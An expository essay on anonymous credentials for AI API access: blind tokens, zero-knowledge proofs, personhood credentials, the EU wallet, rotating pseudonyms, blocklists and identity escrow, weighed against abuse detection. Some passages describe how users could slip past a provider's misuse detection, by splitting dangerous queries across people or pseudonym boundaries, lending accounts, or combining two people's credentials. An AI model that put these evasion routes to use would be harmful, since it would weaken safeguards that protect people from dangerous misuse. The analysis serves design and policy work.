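Privacy Pass is an internet standard that can use blind signatures to make single-use tokens. An inference endpoint could accept them in place of API keys:

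1. Issuance: Ruiz shows her passport to an issuer, which may be the provider's accounts department or an outside company.
2. Payment: She pays $20 by card. Her software creates 1,000 random numbers and blinds them, and the issuer signs them all.
3. Request: Her program attaches one unblinded token to each prompt. The endpoint checks the signature and learns only that some paying, verified customer sent the prompt.
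4. Limit: The endpoint keeps a list of spent tokens and rejects any that it has seen before. When Ruiz has used all 1,000, she has to buy more.
5. Ban: If a prompt asks how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the endpoint can refuse it. But it can't tell which other tokens belong to the same person, so it can't cancel them, and the issuer doesn't know whom to turn away next month.

The first four steps are practical today. The search engine Kagi has let paying subscribers search with such tokens since 2025. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) notes that Cloudflare and Apple have also deployed Privacy Pass, but that its issuers vouch for a solved puzzle or a genuine device, never for a person.

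A careless setup can still reveal Ruiz's identity. If she buys tokens at 9:00 and uses one at 9:01, the issuer and the endpoint can compare timestamps and guess that she sent the prompt. Porcelli suggests collecting tokens well before they are needed. A dishonest issuer could also sign each customer's tokens with a different key, so that the key identifies the customer. Ruiz's software can prevent this by accepting only a key the issuer has published for everyone. The tokens don't hide her IP address.

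Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, applies the idea to a large AI product. It handles requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's device. As Apple describes it, the device attaches a single-use credential based on an RSA blind signature to the request, and another company relays the request so that Apple doesn't see the user's IP address. The device encrypts the prompt for servers whose software Apple has published for inspection, and those servers delete the prompt after answering.

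The arrangement works for Apple because it makes the devices and can recognize genuine ones. It also leaves Apple with no past prompts to examine, which is easier to accept for a company that helps people rewrite emails than for one whose model can write exploits.

### Proving one fact from a document

A blind token carries a single fixed fact, whereas the holder of an anonymous credential can choose which facts from a document to prove. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the web security service Let's Encrypt, gives the example of a website open only to residents of one country. Showing a whole digital ID would reveal the visitor's birthdate and eye color. Showing just the address is better, but an address is still enough to track someone. The website needs only proof that the address is in the right country.

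Selective disclosure lets a user prove one field of her ID without revealing the others, such as her address. A government combines each field with a random number, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The user then shows the provider the signed list, one field, and that field's random number, and the provider checks that the field and number produce a hash on the list. But the list and the signature are the same every time she shows them, so they can be used like a serial number to link her visits.

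One remedy is to give Ruiz a batch of copies, each with its own random numbers and signature, and have her use each copy once. According to slides from HPI, a German research institute, this burdens issuers and wallets, and a malicious issuer could still link the copies because it made them all.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem because it lets a user prove a statement to the provider without revealing the signature or anything else. Ruiz's phone could prove "I hold an ID with a valid government signature, and its address is in a supported country." Porcelli describes a scheme called Longfellow that does this in under a second on a phone, without any change to how governments issue the ID. The published version of Longfellow still reveals at least one field.

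The Dutch identity app Yivi already offers unlinkable proofs, which people use daily in Dutch healthcare, government and education, according to Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today*. The company is describing its own product, but its account suggests that the technique is ready for ordinary users.

Most governments don't certify the facts that matter most for a cybersecurity or biology tier, such as a person's profession. *πCreds* (2026) proposes having a language model read a person's existing online records inside protected hardware and certify a conclusion from them. In principle, the model could read Ruiz's employment records and certify only "works in a biology laboratory". But applicants could choose records that are genuine but misleading, a risk *πCreds* acknowledges.

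*Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (Rufini and Visconti, 2026) shows that two people can cooperate to present one's ID and the other's university degree as if both belonged to the same person. The European Commission's reference software accepted the combination. The attack is possible because single-use copies, which stop websites from linking a person's credentials, also hide the fact that two credentials belong to different people. Rufini and Visconti propose an additional credential certifying that the keys behind both documents came from the same phone. A verifier can check it in less than half a millisecond.

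### One-time tags and anonymous payment

Someone could use an unlinkable credential a million times, or on behalf of a thousand other people, without anyone noticing. One-time tags limit how often it can be used. Ruiz's software hashes her secret key together with the provider's name, the month and a number from 1 to 100. It sends the resulting hash as a tag, with a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the tag correctly from a certified key. The provider rejects any tag it has already seen, so Ruiz gets 100 requests a month, and nobody can tell that the 100 tags are hers. *STAR* (2026) describes an anonymous rate limiter that likewise keeps requests unlinkable unless a user tries to use one slot twice.

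In early 2026, *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Buterin, proposed a harsher penalty for people who reuse a tag. Users place deposits in a blockchain contract. Each request reveals one point on a straight line whose starting height is the user's secret key. One point isn't enough to calculate the key, but reusing a tag reveals a second point on the same line, which is.

Suppose Ruiz's secret is 7 and the slope for her current ticket is 3. A hash of her prompt gives a position *x*, and her software must also send the height *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Her first prompt has *x* = 2, so she sends 13. If she uses the same ticket for another prompt, with *x* = 5, she sends 22. Anyone with both points can calculate the slope, (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3, and then the secret, 13 − 3 × 2 = 7, which lets them claim her deposit. Honest users are safe because the slope changes with every ticket.

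The design also handles answers that vary in cost. Ruiz's software proves that

(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*

where *i* is the number of tickets she has already used, *C* is the maximum price of a request, *D* is her deposit and *R* is the total of her refunds. If she deposits $10 and the maximum price is 50 cents, she can make 20 requests before receiving any refund. If each answer actually costs 10 cents, she gets 40 cents back each time and can make 96 requests. She then has 40 cents left, which is too little to cover the maximum price of another.

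Crapis and Buterin also suggest a second deposit that the provider can destroy if a user breaks its rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations. But they don't explain how the contract would identify the right deposit, because the provider has only a tag that, by design, can't be traced to a deposit.

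In the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that a provider sees more than the tag. The length, cost and timing of each answer can form a pattern that links a user's requests. He suggested charging flat prices for a few fixed sizes, which he estimated would add 20% to 40% to the cost. He also found that an alternative version of the protocol sent the same encrypted balance back to the server that had signed it, so the server could reconstruct each user's full chain of requests. The proposal now changes the balance's appearance each time. Another objection was that the deposit is public, so people watching the blockchain could learn that someone uses a private AI service before that person asks a question.

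A developer in the discussion built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but without the rate limits and penalties.

### Personhood credentials

A deposit shows that someone can pay, but a rich abuser can make many deposits. Limiting each person to one account requires an issuer that knows whom it has already served.

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one credential. The holder has a different pseudonym at each service, calculated from the credential and the service's name. A service can recognize a returning user but can't match its pseudonyms with another service's, even with the issuer's help.

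Such a credential could help a provider enforce a ban. If Anthropic banned the pseudonym that Ruiz used, she couldn't open another account with the same credential, even though Anthropic never learned her name. The credential would also help with a less serious problem that *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes, in which people switch accounts to get more than their share of free AI use.

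Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to a single one, which would have too much power and leave people who distrusted it with no alternative. Having several issuers weakens the limit on how many credentials a person can hold. If a provider accepted credentials from five issuers, someone who qualified for all of them could come back after four bans. That is still far fewer returns than free email addresses allow.

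An issuer that keeps no record of which credential belongs to whom protects its users' privacy, but it can't cancel a stolen one. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, so that a thief has little time to use one and the owner soon gets a replacement.

Lending is harder to prevent. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass a personhood check and hand the account to someone else, much as recruits in the existing market for AI accounts do. Keeping the secret in a phone's security chip stops the owner from copying it, but the owner can still send other people's prompts from that phone. Porcelli concedes that his system can't distinguish a rented token from one a person gives to a program working on their behalf.

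A limit on requests caps what each lender can sell, but it has to be strict. The accounts in the February distillation campaigns averaged about 667 exchanges each, so a limit of 1,000 per person would barely have affected them. A limit of 100 would have forced the labs to find 160,000 people, and it would also have stopped Ruiz's program after 100 papers.

### The EU's digital identity wallet

The European Union is building the infrastructure that personhood credentials would need. Every member state must offer residents a free phone app, the EU Digital Identity Wallet, that holds a digital ID and other documents. Using it is voluntary, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's information system authority (RIA).

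EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to launch a digital identity wallet, and most will miss the deadline. In early 2026 no wallet had been deployed or certified, according to an EU cybersecurity agency document quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*. By mid-September three of the 27 countries had launched one (Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026)). On December 2, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a Latvian official expected practically no country to be on time. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

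The first wallets will also offer less privacy than the cryptography allows. Porcelli found that zero-knowledge proofs are optional in the Commission's reference library and switched off in its reference app. A wallet must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each website, but under the current design a user can have several at the same site and delete them at will, so a provider would achieve little by banning one. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reported warnings from digital rights groups that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

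Any website that wants to request data from a wallet must register first. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check the wallet and hand out blind tokens, which other websites could accept without registering. If a government ran that issuer, it would know who had collected tokens and how often, but not where they used them. It could also revoke someone's ID to cut them off, for example to punish a journalist.

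The table compares the five systems.

| | Privacy Pass | Private Cloud Compute | Personhood credentials | Zero-knowledge API credits | EU wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Only if the issuer limits each person | Not its purpose | One credential per person from each issuer | None; one person can make many deposits | One ID per person, but several pseudonyms |
| Proof of an attribute | One fixed fact per signing key | Eligible Apple user | Being a person | Ability to pay | Facts in certified documents |
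| Revocation | Wait for the tokens to expire | Wait for the credentials to run out | Ban the pseudonym | Destroy a deposit, by a method not fully explained | State can revoke the ID; user can replace a banned pseudonym |
| Resistance to lending | Low; tokens are easy to pass on | Some; requests go through the user's device | Some, through expiry and repeat checks | Some; a borrower with the key can take the deposit | Some; the key stays in the phone, but its owner can use it for others |
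| Detection across requests | None | None once the server deletes the prompt | Within one service | None | Within one service, while the user keeps one pseudonym |
| Status in December 2026 | Deployed, but not to verify people | In use since 2024 | Designed | Proposed, with a partial demonstration | Launched in a few countries |

### What full unlinkability rules out

Better engineering could not fill the gaps in the detection row. In the newspaper treasure hunt, the three questions about Latin, a tide and a street name could come from one hunter, or from three strangers who ask one each. Unlinkability means that the provider's records look the same in both cases, so any rule that catches the hunter must also catch the strangers.

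A provider could still detect some abuse. It can refuse a prompt that is dangerous by itself. A program that continues a conversation through an API often resends the earlier messages, so the provider can examine the whole conversation without knowing who is having it. It could also spot and refuse the near-identical prompts of a distillation campaign, but it couldn't close the accounts behind them. The provider would lose the ability to connect one person's separate conversations.

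In principle, the user could carry the record instead. In Crapis and Buterin's alternative protocol, the server adds refunds to an encrypted balance that it can't read. A provider could use the same method to add a tick to a hidden record whenever Ruiz asked one of the three questions. With each new request, her software would prove that the record had fewer than three ticks. This gives up a little unlinkability, because someone who can't produce the proof reveals that they asked all three. The method also works only for patterns that the provider has defined in advance.

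### A pseudonym that changes each month

A simpler compromise is to let the provider link a customer's requests for a limited time. Ruiz's software could calculate a pseudonym from her secret key, the provider's name and the current month. The provider could then examine everything she asked in November, but in December she would look like a new customer.

Attackers can exploit the time limit because the pseudonym changes at the end of each month. A three-day treasure hunt has about a one in ten chance of crossing the end of a month by accident, and an attacker who knows the rule can start on the 30th. The provider might try to prevent this by requiring a second pseudonym that changes in the middle of each month. But one pseudonym would then always stay the same while the other changed, so the provider could track a customer indefinitely.

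How long each pseudonym lasts also determines how much privacy the customer gets. Osei, the payroll clerk, asked his questions about health, work and religion within one month. A monthly pseudonym would link those questions, while a daily one would probably separate them. But with daily pseudonyms, the provider would miss most attacks that take longer than an afternoon.

### Anonymous blocklists

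If a service bans a user by pseudonym, the ban ends when the pseudonym expires. Anonymous blocklists can make the ban last without revealing who is on the list. Porcelli cites Nymble, an early system that let websites block misbehaving users of anonymity networks without learning their addresses. In some later designs, users themselves prove that they aren't on the list.

Suppose a provider bans one of November's pseudonyms and publishes it. In December, every customer's software must prove, without revealing its secret key, that the key doesn't produce the banned pseudonym when combined with "November". Ruiz's software can do this, but the banned person's can't. The provider can therefore keep out people it has banned without linking honest customers' pseudonyms from one month to the next.

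In the simplest version, the proof gets longer with every account on the ban list, and Anthropic bans so many accounts that its list would be very long. Software could make the proof once a month instead of for every request. The issuer would also have to reissue the same secret to anyone who lost a phone, because otherwise a banned user could escape the ban by reporting a loss.

For individual customers, a monthly pseudonym with a blocklist seems better than either requiring a passport or making users completely unlinkable. It lets a provider detect most patterns of misuse and enforce bans, and a stolen database would show only one month of questions under each meaningless label. But the provider couldn't give the police a name after a serious crime.

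### Identity in escrow

Escrow makes it possible to identify a user later. Ruiz's software encrypts her verified name so that the provider can't read it, attaches the encrypted name to her requests, and proves that it matches the name on her ID. Someone other than the provider holds the decryption key and uses it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order concerning a particular request.

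The key's holders can share it so that none of them can uncover a user's name alone. They can use the same straight-line method as the zero-knowledge API credits. The key is the line's starting height, and each of five trustees gets one point on the line. Any two trustees can calculate the key because two points determine a line, while one trustee alone learns nothing about it. A more complicated curve could require three or four trustees.

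Encryption can require a set number of trustees to cooperate before a name is revealed, but it can't ensure that they have good reasons. Two trustees in the same country, for example, could receive the same secret court order. If the trustees reconstructed the key carelessly and someone stole it, the thief could decrypt every name encrypted with it, including those on old requests. A safer system would have the trustees decrypt one name together without assembling the key, and would replace the key often.

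Escrow helps only after someone has noticed the harm. It doesn't help the provider detect a pattern, and the name it reveals may belong to someone who lent out their account. It would be most useful when a crime leaves evidence elsewhere, as in the Sherlock Holmes case, where investigators already had some of the prompts.

### Prompts that identify their author

An anonymous token does not hide identifying details in the user's prompts. If Ruiz asks a model to improve a grant application, the text probably includes her name, her laboratory and her colleagues. Programmers paste in code with their employer's name at the top. Thelma Arnold's AOL searches were enough to identify her, and a prompt is usually much longer than a search.

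Writing style can also link texts that contain no names, because software can compare people's punctuation, favorite phrases and spelling mistakes across many documents. A participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal cited research that uses language models to match authors among tens of thousands of candidates. An AI provider is well placed to try this, since it has both the texts and the models.

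Hiding a customer's identity has some value even if the prompts aren't protected, although another participant concluded that there was little point in it. Tokens prevent a thief or a court that obtains the provider's records from looking up a person's whole history by name. They would have to reconstruct it by guesswork, and some of the guesses would be wrong. Many prompts, such as a request to convert a recipe to metric units, reveal almost nothing about their author.

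If a provider linked anonymous requests by writing style to catch abusers, it would undo much of the privacy it had promised. Because those links are guesses, it might also suspend one person for what another had written. Customers could protect themselves by having a small model on their own device remove names and rewrite each prompt in a neutral style before sending it. That would work for a question about tides, but Ruiz couldn't use it to get comments on her own prose.
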